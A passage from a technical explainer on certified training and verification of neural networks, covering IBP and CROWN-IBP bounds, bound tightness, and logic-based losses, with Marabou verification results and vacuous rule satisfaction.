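Any such mixture is sound because both bounds are sound. In the small network, β = ½ gives an upper bound of 2. Zhang and colleagues usually lowered β from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so a network trained with CROWN-IBP typically finishes training on plain IBP. The tighter bounds mainly help training get through its unstable early phase.

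Zhang and colleagues dropped the tighter bounds later in training because they conjectured that linear bounds restrict the network too much when ε is large. In a small MNIST network trained with an older method based on linear bounds, the weights of one layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly once ε passed about 0.2, while the share of images that could not be certified began to rise. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. For CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout. The 2026 search by Kaulen and colleagues supports this choice, since certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best with a fairly high final β at 2/255 and a final β near zero at 8/255.

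### Starting with narrower intervals

The best early published results for IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 came from 2,000 to 3,200 epochs of training. Shi and colleagues traced the need for such long schedules to two problems and cut training to 160 epochs.

One problem is the size of the random weights with which training begins. If a unit has n inputs, the intervals widen at each layer by an average factor of

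(n/2) × (average absolute weight)

The factor ½ accounts for ReLU halving the average width at the start of training. For a layer with n inputs, standard software draws weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. This works for ordinary signals, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel and their sum grows only like √n. Radii never cancel, so they grow by a factor proportional to √n at every layer. For the common Xavier initialisation, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs.

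Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. This makes the average absolute weight 2/n and the factor exactly 1.

The other problem is that IBP training switches off too many ReLUs. The interval of an inactive ReLU has no width, which lowers the certified loss, but a ReLU that is always off contributes nothing to the classification. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. This counteracts the problem by moving the centres of the intervals towards zero. Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation after every layer, whereas earlier work used it for only some layers.

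They also added two penalties during the ramp-up. One applies when a layer's intervals become much wider on average than the input intervals. The other applies when the active ReLUs contribute much more or much less than the inactive ones to the layer's mean and variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final phase uses only the certified loss.

The changes work best together. With 160 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, full batch normalisation raised certified accuracy from 30.6% to 33.0%, and adding the new initialisation and both penalties raised it to 34.4%. The new initialisation didn't help without the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that its smaller weights may hamper early training, when ε is still tiny and the task is close to ordinary classification.

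### Why loose bounds train well

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at ε = 0.3 and found that tighter bounds tended to produce worse networks. Their precision score measures how much each kind of bound can prove about an ordinarily trained network over a range of ε.

| Bounds used in training | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training |
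|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for undecided ReLUs, exact expressions for the rest) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines for each undecided ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

In principle, tighter bounds need not lower the score. hBox, for instance, can prove everything that IBP can prove about any given network, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for IBP. hBox's lower score must come from gradient descent failing to find good weights.

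Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons for this. Some tight bounds change very unevenly as the weights change, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Other tight bounds jump. The small network shows such a jump if its second unit gets an adjustable constant b, so that f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + b), and x runs from −1 to 1. At b = 0.01, CROWN-IBP sets the slope of the lower line to 1 and gives an upper bound of 0.99. At b = −0.01, it sets the slope to 0 and the bound is 2. For b just below zero, the bound doesn't depend on b, so its gradient with respect to b is zero even though a tiny increase in b would halve the bound. The IBP bound is 2 on both sides of zero, so it doesn't jump there.

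These two properties fit the results, but they are hard to test separately because when Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds to improve one property, they often made another worse.

Smoothness explains why gradient descent can make progress with IBP. IBP can prove properties after training, even though its bounds are often loose, because training on the bounds favours weights that make them tight. The same function can have loose bounds in one network and exact bounds in another. For x between −1 and 2, the small network computes the same values as 1 − ReLU(−x). In this second form, IBP gives −x the interval −2 to 1, ReLU(−x) the interval 0 to 1, and the output the interval 0 to 1, which is exact.

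In 2020 Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact IBP bounds. They didn't prove that training will find such a network. Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, IBP training of a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer reaches a state in which the IBP bounds certify every training example. But their proof requires ε to be below a limit that shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples and is far below the radii used in practice. Above that limit their analysis gives no guarantee, however wide the network is.

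Experiments show the adaptation more directly. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with IBP alone and then with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 91.8% of the test images and the solver certified 92.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver certified 50.0%.

Networks trained with IBP adapt specifically to IBP's bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with IBP on MNIST, again at ε = 0.3. They certified 89.3% of the images with IBP bounds but only 34.7% with CROWN, although CROWN is much tighter on ordinary networks. The −ReLU(x) example shows how this can happen, since CROWN's lower line allows negative values that the ReLU never takes.

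### Measuring tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the adaptation a measure. They defined tightness as

τ = (radius of the smallest interval that contains all true outputs) / (radius of the IBP interval)

The small network has τ = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and its rewritten version has τ = 1. IBP loses no precision when τ = 1, but its bounds are almost useless when τ is near 0.

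Most of their proofs concern networks without ReLUs, which are easier to analyse. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and then W₂, and an input radius of ε, the true output radii are |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP radii are |W₂||W₁|ε. The true radii can be smaller because contributions of opposite sign can cancel when the matrices are multiplied, whereas IBP takes absolute values before multiplying. The two are equal if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the contributions along all paths through the hidden units have the same sign.

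Requiring exact bounds severely restricts the signs in the combined matrix. For a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

Random weights are very far from meeting the condition. Mao and colleagues proved that the expected tightness of a two-layer network falls as 1/√width, to about 0.056 for 500 hidden units, and that tightness falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights does not change tightness because it changes both radii by the same factor. Shi and colleagues' initialisation therefore keeps the intervals from growing but does not improve their tightness.

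Mao and colleagues also proved that, under several technical assumptions, a small step in IBP training that reduces the extra loss caused by the intervals never lowers the tightness τ. A later version of the paper includes computer-checked proofs of all these results.

For ReLU networks they measured tightness for very small regions around each image, in which no ReLU changes state. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from the true tightness by only 2.2% on average at ε = 0.1, twice the training radius. They then compared IBP with training on PGD attacks, using a four-layer network on CIFAR-10:

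| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training made the bounds more than a hundred times as tight as PGD training did, but clean accuracy was 18 to 27 percentage points lower. The restriction on signs may explain the lower accuracy, because a network whose contributions cannot cancel can represent fewer functions and so fits the data less well.

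If that is right, a larger network should recover some of the loss, and adding width should help more than adding depth, because depth reduces tightness much faster. Accuracy on the training images peaked at a depth of seven layers but kept rising with width, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to 16 times the usual width. The benefit of extra width on new images was small. Doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.9% to 56.2% at ε = 2/255 but lowered it from 34.2% to 34.0% at ε = 8/255.

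A network can be provably robust without nearly exact IBP bounds, since a verifier with tighter bounds can do the final check. On the same four-layer network at 2/255, SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around an attacked input, had a tightness of only 0.182. Its certified accuracy was still higher than IBP's, at 57.7% compared with 51.3%, and its clean accuracy was 75.6%.

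## What does a loss of zero prove under each method?

The two training losses lie on opposite sides of the worst loss in the region:

loss at the attacked point ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from sound bounds

The second inequality needs a suitable loss as well as sound bounds. For classifiers, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) requires the loss to rise with the score of any wrong class and to stay the same if every score shifts by the same amount. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. For a single comparison such as f(x) ≤ 1.5, the DL2 loss is max(0, f(x) − 1.5). This loss never falls as f(x) rises, so substituting an upper bound on f(x) gives an upper bound on the loss.

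If the loss is zero exactly when the property holds at an input, and positive otherwise, the inequality has these consequences:

| | Zero | Above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the attacked point | proves nothing about the rest of the region | the property fails, and the point is a counterexample |
| Loss computed from sound bounds | the property holds throughout the region | proves nothing |

An attack can therefore refute a property but never prove it, while bounds can prove a property but never refute it.

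In their 2024 comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues describe the attack-based loss in one passage as an upper bound on the worst loss and in another as a lower bound. It is a lower bound, as Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, which both passages cite. The difference matters because an upper bound of zero would prove the property.

### A missed violation

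The small network of the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), rises from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0, then stays at 1 up to x = 2. A third hidden unit turns it into

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

The two functions are identical up to x = 1.5. Beyond that point, g rises with slope 2 and reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 2. If the property requires an output of at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 2, f satisfies it, but g violates it at every x above 1.75.

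A search that starts at x = 0.5 finds g = 1, so the DL2 loss is 0. The function is flat there, so the search never moves and reports no violation.

A random start may do better. The DL2 loss has a slope only where g exceeds 1.5, which is the last 0.25 of an interval of length 3, so a random start finds a gradient with probability 1/12. The unclipped loss, g(x) − 1.5, also has a slope between x = 1.5 and x = 1.75, where the property still holds. Any start above x = 1.5 then climbs to the violation, which doubles the probability to 1/6. Starts below x = 0 also climb, but with small steps they stop at the edge of the flat stretch. Fischer and colleagues' search, which minimises the loss of the negated property, also succeeds from any start above x = 1.5.

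Twenty random starts would all miss the violation with a probability of about 18% under the DL2 loss and 3% under the unclipped loss. Misses become much more likely with more inputs. If a violation required each of ten inputs to lie in the top sixth of its range, and the loss were flat everywhere else, a random start would have about a one in 60 million chance of finding it.

Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, propose replacing DL2's clipped comparison with the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(a − b)), whose slope is never zero. This removes the flatness that the logic adds, but not flatness in the network. At x = 0.5, a small change in x doesn't change g(x), so any loss computed from g(x) alone has zero slope there.

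Bounds don't depend on a starting point. The input of the third unit lies between −2.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. With a weight of 2, it adds at most 1 to IBP's earlier upper bound of 3, which makes 4. CROWN-IBP replaces the new ReLU with its upper line, (x + 1)/6, and gets

g(x) ≤ 1 + (x + 1)/3

This is 2 at x = 2, the true maximum. Both upper bounds exceed 1.5, so neither method certifies g. The DL2 losses for the two networks are:

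| Network | Search from x = 0.5 | True worst loss | CROWN-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, which violates the property | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| f, which satisfies it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The search gives both networks the same loss, so the logic loss does not steer training towards f, and training will favour g if g fits the data slightly better. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the general point that the loss looks lower than it is where a lower bound is loose, which can lead gradient descent to the wrong weights. Gradient descent tends to move away from weights where an upper bound is loose, because the loss looks higher there than it is.

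### A false alarm

IBP does not miss violations, but it can give a positive loss when there are none. It gives f a loss of 1.5 although f satisfies the property everywhere, so training continues to change the weights.

The network can be written as a·ReLU(x + 1) − b·ReLU(x), with a and b both starting at 1. While both are positive, IBP's upper bound is 3a, regardless of b. If training adjusts only these two weights and uses only the IBP loss, it leaves b unchanged and lowers a to 0.5, where the bound reaches 1.5. The loss is then zero and the property is proved, but the output at x = 2 has dropped from 1 to −0.5, so the network no longer computes the function it had learned.

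In real training, the ordinary loss penalizes such a change, and the inner weights can move too. The rewritten form 1 − ReLU(−x) is a harmless repair, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

After training, a verifier can resolve a false alarm by dividing the region into pieces. On a piece from p to q with p ≥ 0, IBP's upper bound on f is (q + 1) − p, or 1 plus the width of the piece. Four pieces of width 0.5 cover 0 to 2, each with an upper bound of 1.5, and the piece from −1 to 0 has an upper bound of 1. Five runs of IBP, one per piece, therefore prove the property, which a single run over the whole region could not do. No division can certify g, because x = 2 is a real counterexample. Adding more starting points to a search makes it less likely to miss a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists.

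### When zero does not mean true

A loss of zero computed from bounds proves the property only if the logic never assigns zero to a false formula. DL2 meets this condition, but Łukasiewicz logic does not, so Affeldt and colleagues list it as inadequate relative to ordinary true-or-false logic.

The problem is its "or", which adds the two truth values and caps the sum at 1. At f = 2, both parts of the formula "f ≤ 1 or f ≥ 3" are false, but the comparison rule from the 2024 study gives them truth values of 0.67 and 0.8. Their sum exceeds 1, so the formula counts as completely true and its loss is zero. Even a sound upper bound of zero on this loss would therefore not prove that the formula holds.

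Signed logics use a different test because their values can be negative. In Quantitative Linear Logic, the value of an "and" is never lower than that of its falsest part, so a value of zero or less proves that every part holds at that input. The value of a two-part "or" can be lower than that of its truest part by up to log(2)/p, so proving that at least one part holds requires a value of −log(2)/p or less. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues say it is a limitation that no link has been proved between the value of the loss and satisfaction of the original property, since evaluating a loss takes much less computation than running a verifier.

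In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to DL2's theorem. They argue that a result about a loss of exactly zero is of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why merely lowering the loss should help. They want a logic in which a low loss guarantees the property.

The first part of this objection is convincing for equations such as f(x) = 5, where the loss is zero at only one output value, but it is too strong for inequalities. In the MNIST experiment that compared DL2 with Quantitative Linear Logic, the attack using the DL2 loss found no violation for any test image, so the loss was zero at every point the attack returned. These zeros showed only that the property held at those individual points. When Flinkow and colleagues ran Marabou on a sample of the same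 images, it refuted the property for about 47% of them.

Capucci and colleagues' own theorem equates the loss with a degree of satisfaction rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It covers propositional formulas, which cannot themselves express "for every input".

### Reading the proof from the margins

Certified training for classifiers normally uses cross-entropy. The certified loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)), where dᵢ is an upper bound on wrong class i's lead over the correct class. This loss never reaches zero, because every exponential is positive. Researchers therefore check the bounds themselves, and the proof requires every dᵢ to be negative.

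Mao and colleagues give an example of a false alarm in a small two-class network. The wrong class's lead is at most −0.3 anywhere in the region, so the classification is robust. But IBP's upper bound on the lead is 0.6, and the certificate fails because that bound is positive. The true worst-case loss is 0.55 and the certified loss is 1.04, so neither loss is zero.

A certified loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, still proves robustness for that image, because if any dᵢ is zero or more, the sum of exponentials is at least 1 and the loss is at least ln 2. A higher loss doesn't rule robustness out. With ten classes and every dᵢ at −1, for example, the loss is 1.46 although the image is certified. The average loss over a set of images also limits the share that can be uncertified. Every uncertified image adds at least 0.69 to the total, so if the average is 0.1, at most 14% of the images can be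 uncertified.

This reasoning fails for many recent training losses, which are designed to lie between the two sides of the inequality. CC-IBP, one of the methods De Palma builds on, computes its loss from a weighted average of the leads at an attacked input and the leads according to IBP. The weight α on the IBP part ranges from 0 (the attack-based loss) to 1 (the certified loss).

For g, the search from x = 0.5 gives an output of 1, and IBP gives 4. With α = 0.1, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. This is below 1.5, so the DL2 loss is zero even though g reaches 2. Networks trained on such mixtures may well be robust, but a verifier has to prove it after training.

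### Which inputs a guarantee covers

A proof covers only the region for which the bounds were computed, which for images is the ball around one picture. Urban and Miné therefore describe the aim of certified training as robustness on all training inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) also distinguishes a certificate at a fixed set of points from one for the whole model.

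Verifying test images doesn't remove this limit. For their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues ran a verifier on 500 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and they point out that verifying all 10,000 would still guarantee nothing about unseen data. Certified accuracy combines proofs about individual test images into a statistical estimate for new images, but it doesn't identify which new images will be robust. For example, Gowal and colleagues' figure of 91.8% for MNIST has a sampling error of about half a percentage point either way, provided that new images come from the same source as the test images.

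A user can run IBP on a new image. Because the image has no label, IBP can prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball around it, and that prediction may be wrong.

A property over a fixed box avoids the problem of unseen data, because the region is the same in training and in use. If sound bounds give a DL2 loss of zero for the head-on property of ACAS Xu, the property holds for every encounter in the box, including those that no data set contains. The loss must be zero for the final weights, and because training computes each loss before it updates the weights, the bounds must be recomputed after the last update. The proof doesn't cover encounters outside the box, such as one with an intruder 1,400 feet away, because the head-on property only covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

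Such boxes can be large, so a single bound calculation is less likely to succeed. Urban and Miné report that the verifier RefineZono first divided the input region into 6,300 pieces to prove one of the harder ACAS Xu properties.

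## How often do networks trained with logic losses pass a verifier, and what accuracy do they lose?

A logic loss of zero doesn't prove that the property holds in the rest of the region, so a network trained with a logic loss still has to pass a verifier. Flinkow and colleagues verified such networks in their 2024 comparison of logics and again in their 2026 study of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). Marabou proved the property for between 0% and 99% of the images, depending on the logic and the property.

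### Perfect under attack, mostly unproved

In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. It had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 filters, and two further layers, with 16 and 10 units. The property required the true digit's score to be at least 3 throughout a ball with ε = 0.4. They chose this property partly because Marabou could check it. Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, or properties that compare the network's outputs at two different inputs.

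After training with DL2 or a fuzzy logic, an attack found no violation for any test image. Marabou then checked 500 of the images at five values of ε, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. It proved the property for the following shares of the 500:

| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 39.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 99.0% | 76.8% | 36.6% | 23.4% | 14.6% |
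| Fuzzy logic | 99.6% | 73.6% | 31.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

The percentages in the paper are higher because they leave out timeouts. At ε = 0.4, Marabou decided 356 images for DL2 and proved the property for 73 of them (20.5%). For fuzzy logic, it decided 293 and proved the property for 27 (9.2%). The images that timed out could all satisfy the property or all violate it, so the true share of images that satisfy it lies between 14.6% and 43.4% for DL2 and between 5.4% and 46.8% for fuzzy logic. These ranges overlap too much to show that DL2 is better. With both logics, Marabou found violations for more than half of the images, and the attack had found none of these violations.

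The attack also did badly on the network trained only on data, where it must have missed most of the violations. It found none for 79.7% of the test images, yet Marabou refuted the property for all 500 that it checked. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the high figure to the weakness of the property, which a network can satisfy by scoring every digit above 3, but that can't be the main reason, because the property was false for every image in the sample.

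Because of this weakness, a proof doesn't show that the network classifies the image correctly. A network could satisfy the property just by adding the same number to all ten scores, which changes neither the predicted digit nor the cross-entropy loss. Also limiting the other nine scores would have required ten questions per image instead of one.

Clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.1% with DL2 and to 94.9% with fuzzy logic.

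### Results with Quantitative Linear Logic

For the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained similarly small networks with five random seeds for each logic and did not tune the training for individual logics. Timeouts count as unproved in the percentages below, and "±" gives the standard deviation across the seeds.

One property again set a threshold for the true class's score. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Marabou proved it for 24.2% of images with DL2 and 93.4% with QLL. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, the figures were 15.2% and 99.0%. With QLL, Marabou did not refute the property for any of the remaining images on either data set, and clean accuracy was within a percentage point of that from ordinary training. Signal temporal logic (STL) gave the same results as QLL because both translate a single comparison in the same way.

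The property is easy to satisfy because the network can raise all ten scores together without changing its predictions. Unlike DL2, a signed loss keeps pushing the true class's score up after it passes the threshold. The study used the same formula for training and verification, so it doesn't show whether DL2 would match the signed loss if training used a stricter threshold than verification.

Local robustness is harder because it requires the true class to outscore the others, so raising all the scores doesn't help. The table below shows results on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The middle two columns show how often an attack failed to find a violation, first using the training loss and then using the QLL loss.

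| Training | Clean accuracy | No violation, own loss | No violation, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four fuzzy logics | 97.5–97.6% | 92.3–94.7% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2–0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0% |

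The fuzzy logics look best when the attack uses their own loss, but the QLL attack found violations for more than 99% of the same images. Constraint security is therefore a poor predictor of verified satisfaction when the attack uses the training loss.

DL2's mean of 10.4% comes almost entirely from one network. For the standard deviation to be 21.6 across five networks, one must have scored just under 50% and the other four close to zero. That one network did about as well as the average QLL network. QLL's results also varied a lot, so five seeds give only a rough estimate of its lead.

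For this property, the share of images proved robust is the certified accuracy. The QLL networks classified 96.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but Marabou could certify fewer than half. The true share of robust images is probably between 46% and 68%, because the attack found violations for the other 32%. At half the radius, ε = 0.1, Marabou proved robustness for 88.2% of images with QLL and 38.6% with DL2. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, the proved share was 23.2 ± 9.6% with QLL and zero with DL2 and STL.

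### Clothes, shoes and dice

QLL's largest lead was on the Fashion-MNIST property that requires the true class to outscore every class from the opposite group. At ε = 0.1, the study reports:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 87.4% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| STL, ν = 1 | 87.0% | 28.4 ± 16.0% | 34.4% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6% |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 2.0% |
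| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9% | 90.4 ± 12.6% | 8.2% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 12.0% |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3% | 88.0 ± 11.4% | 10.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the result for hardness p = 1, 97.4%, while its table of selected results gives the one for p = 5, 87.2%. Most of the difference comes from timeouts, since Marabou refuted the property for fewer than 2% of the images at every hardness. The time limit doesn't explain QLL's lead over DL2, because DL2 would reach only 67.6% even if the property held for every image that timed out.

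The study's third data set consists of 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The network must identify the three visible numbers. Since two opposite faces can never be visible together, one property forbids the network from predicting both. A stricter property requires it to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair.

On the weaker property at ε = 4/255, both signed logics had far higher proof rates than the rest. STL's was between 71.5% and 82.4%, depending on ν, and QLL's between 69.7% and 82.9%, depending on p. DL2's was 13.5% and the fuzzy logics' about 12%, close to the 12.4% from training on data alone. Two of the fuzzy logics, Gödel and Łukasiewicz, had the same reported clean accuracy and proof rate as training on data alone, which suggests that their logic losses had almost no effect.

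The stricter property was difficult for every logic. Marabou proved it for 14.7 ± 10.3% of images on networks trained with QLL (5.9% undecided) and 10.6 ± 9.1% on networks trained with STL (4.4% undecided). Training on data alone gave 6.2%, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics gave 2.9% to 5.9%. There are only 68 test images, so QLL's lead over STL is about three images, well within the variation between seeds.

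QLL had substantially higher verified rates than every competing logic on local robustness and the clothing property. STL tied with QLL on the threshold property and did about as well on the weaker dice property, although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL's rates were substantially higher on every property.

Results for the weaker dice property have varied widely between reports. In January 2026, *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) reported that Marabou proved it for 83.8% of images with DL2 at ε = 4/255. Flinkow and Monahan reported 51.5% in March, and the May study, which averaged over five seeds, reported 13.5%. In both earlier reports, a new logic then in development reached 100%, and it still reached more than 90% at ε = 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 77.5% in January and 78.9% in March, compared with 85.8% for ordinary training. In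 the May study, QLL lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on this property, but the property was also proved for fewer images.

### What might explain QLL's lead

Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the signed loss is one of several causes. The results on the threshold property support this, but STL's loss is also signed, and training with it produced no proofs of local robustness at ε = 0.2.

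They also suggest that it helps if "and" and "or" approximate the maximum and minimum. They consider the evidence inconclusive because Gödel logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum, performed similarly to Yager logic, which approximates them, and product logic, which does neither. QLL's results don't support the idea either, since it did best on the clothing property at p = 1, where its "and" is furthest from the maximum.

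A third suggestion is shadow-lifting, which means that improving any part of an "and" improves the whole. Most fuzzy logics lack this property and did badly, but product logic has it and did no better. STL has it only where all the parts have the same value. Flinkow and colleagues found that the slopes of STL's "and" often point in quite different directions from those of the maximum. As an earlier example showed, raising one of two failing conditions can even lower the value of STL's "and". A training step would then push that condition the wrong way. Local robustness joins nine comparisons, so this may happen often.

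Capucci and colleagues trace the poor results of the older logics to operations that are foreign to machine learning. QLL uses operations that are already common there, and for local robustness the match is very close. Its formula compares the true class with all ten classes, including itself, and the comparison with itself has the value 0. The QLL loss is therefore

(1/p) ln(1 + Σ exp(p × (score of i − score of y))), summed over the wrong classes i

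At p = 1, this is the cross-entropy loss. Training with it on attacked inputs is ordinary adversarial training, which the study combines with the usual loss on the unaltered images. At p = 5, the loss concentrates more on the wrong class with the highest score. QLL's lead on local robustness may therefore come largely from adversarial training with a good loss. The study can't show whether it does, because its baseline used neither a logic nor attacks. The clothing property isn't ordinary classification, so QLL's lead there is better evidence that the logic itself helps.

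Flinkow and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that they cannot adequately explain QLL's results. They suspect that its smooth "and" and "or" are close enough to the exact operators that a network with a low loss also tends to satisfy the true property. They also call their experiments purely demonstrative because the networks and data sets are small.

### When the property works against the task

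Most of the drops in accuracy so far are three points or less. They are often larger for standard robustness, which limits how much the network's output may change within the ball. This property doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a network that gives the same output for every image satisfies it perfectly. The logic loss therefore conflicts with the prediction loss.

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on this property in the 2024 comparison and the 2025 study. In the table, δ is the largest change allowed in any output.

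| Data set | ε | δ | Accuracy, data only | Accuracy, DL2 | Accuracy, fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2025) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 86.3% |
| MNIST (2024) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 99.2% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (2024) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 89.8% | 79.2% | 75.2% |

In return, the share of images for which an attack found no violation rose from below 1% to between 58% and 93%. No verifier checked these networks, and the Marabou results above show how misleading attack-based figures can be.

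The gliding drone's controller in the 2025 study lost precision in a similar way. It outputs a number between 0.181 and 0.193, and after ordinary training its typical error was 3% of that range. Training it to pitch the drone down when far above its path raised the error to about 5.5%. Limiting how quickly the output could change with the input raised the error most, to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic.

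Accuracy falls much less when the property agrees with the task. In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs, which they sorted into six groups such as speed limits and danger signs. The property required the combined probability of each group to be at most 2% or at least 98%, so that the group would be predicted with confidence even if the network confused one speed limit with another. A confident, correct prediction already satisfies this property. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to between 98.1% and 98.3%, while the share of images without a known violation rose from 63.6% to between 88.6% and 94.2%.

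### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

The largest losses came from rules of the form "if A, then B", which a network can satisfy by making A false (vacuous satisfaction). *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) uses "shortcut satisfaction" for the broader problem of a network settling on one easy way to satisfy a formula. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls the tendency to negate A "implication bias".

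Flinkow and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on ten such rules, one for each class. For example, if the probability of "cat" was at least 0.1, then "dog" had to be at least as probable as "frog". With five of the eight logics, accuracy fell from 62.8% to between 13% and 19%, because the networks gave the correct class a low probability so its rule did not apply.

A network can't avoid all ten rules at once, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.1. But it can avoid nine by putting almost all the probability on one class, whatever the picture shows. A network that always gave the same answer would be right 10% of the time, not far below the accuracy of the five collapsed networks.

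The formulas for "if" may explain why some logics collapsed and others did not. Suppose a network gives an attacked picture of a cat a probability of 0.025 for "cat", 0.01 for "dog" and 0.09 for "frog". The rule holds because "cat" is below 0.1, so DL2 gives the picture a loss of zero and does not train on it. The fuzzy comparison, however, gives the "if" part a truth value of 0.4 and the "then" part 0.2. Reichenbach logic, which uses the same "and" and "or" as product logic, defines the truth of "if x, then y" as 1 − x + xy. Its slope is y − 1 = −0.8 for the "if" part and x = 0.4 for the "then" part. Training therefore pushes "cat" down twice as hard as it pushes the "then" part up, although the picture shows a cat.

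The same calculation for the other logics gives the ratios in this table:

| Logic | Push on "if" part ÷ push on "then" part | Clean accuracy | No violation found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | – | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | no push on either | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 0 | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| Goguen | 0.5 | 52.5% | 79.7% |
| Yager | 0.8 | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 18.7% | 97.1% |
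| Reichenbach | 2 | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 2 | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| Kleene-Dienes | "if" part only | 13.9% | 21.8% |

Accuracy is much lower for the logics that push about as hard, or harder, on the "if" part. Four of the five networks whose accuracy collapsed satisfied the rules at more than 99% of random points, but the attack still found violations for at least three quarters of the images.

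This calculation covers only one input, and the ratio doesn't predict every result. In the MNIST experiment with even and odd digits, Gödel logic never acted directly on the "if" parts of the rules, yet each "if" part was false for about 95% of the images in the network trained with it. The "if" and "then" parts depended on the same ten probabilities, so changing one also changed the other.

The MNIST networks also show that high accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. Each "if" part concerned the combined probability of five digits, and a network can keep that sum low while still giving the correct digit the highest probability. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% with every logic. The four logics whose networks always made one rule's "if" part false had the best results under attack, with no violation found for more than 99% of the images. A verifier wouldn't detect the problem either, because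 a rule is true whenever its "if" part is false. Flinkow and colleagues detected it by counting how often each "if" part was false.

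## How often do networks trained on bounds pass a verifier, and what accuracy do they lose?

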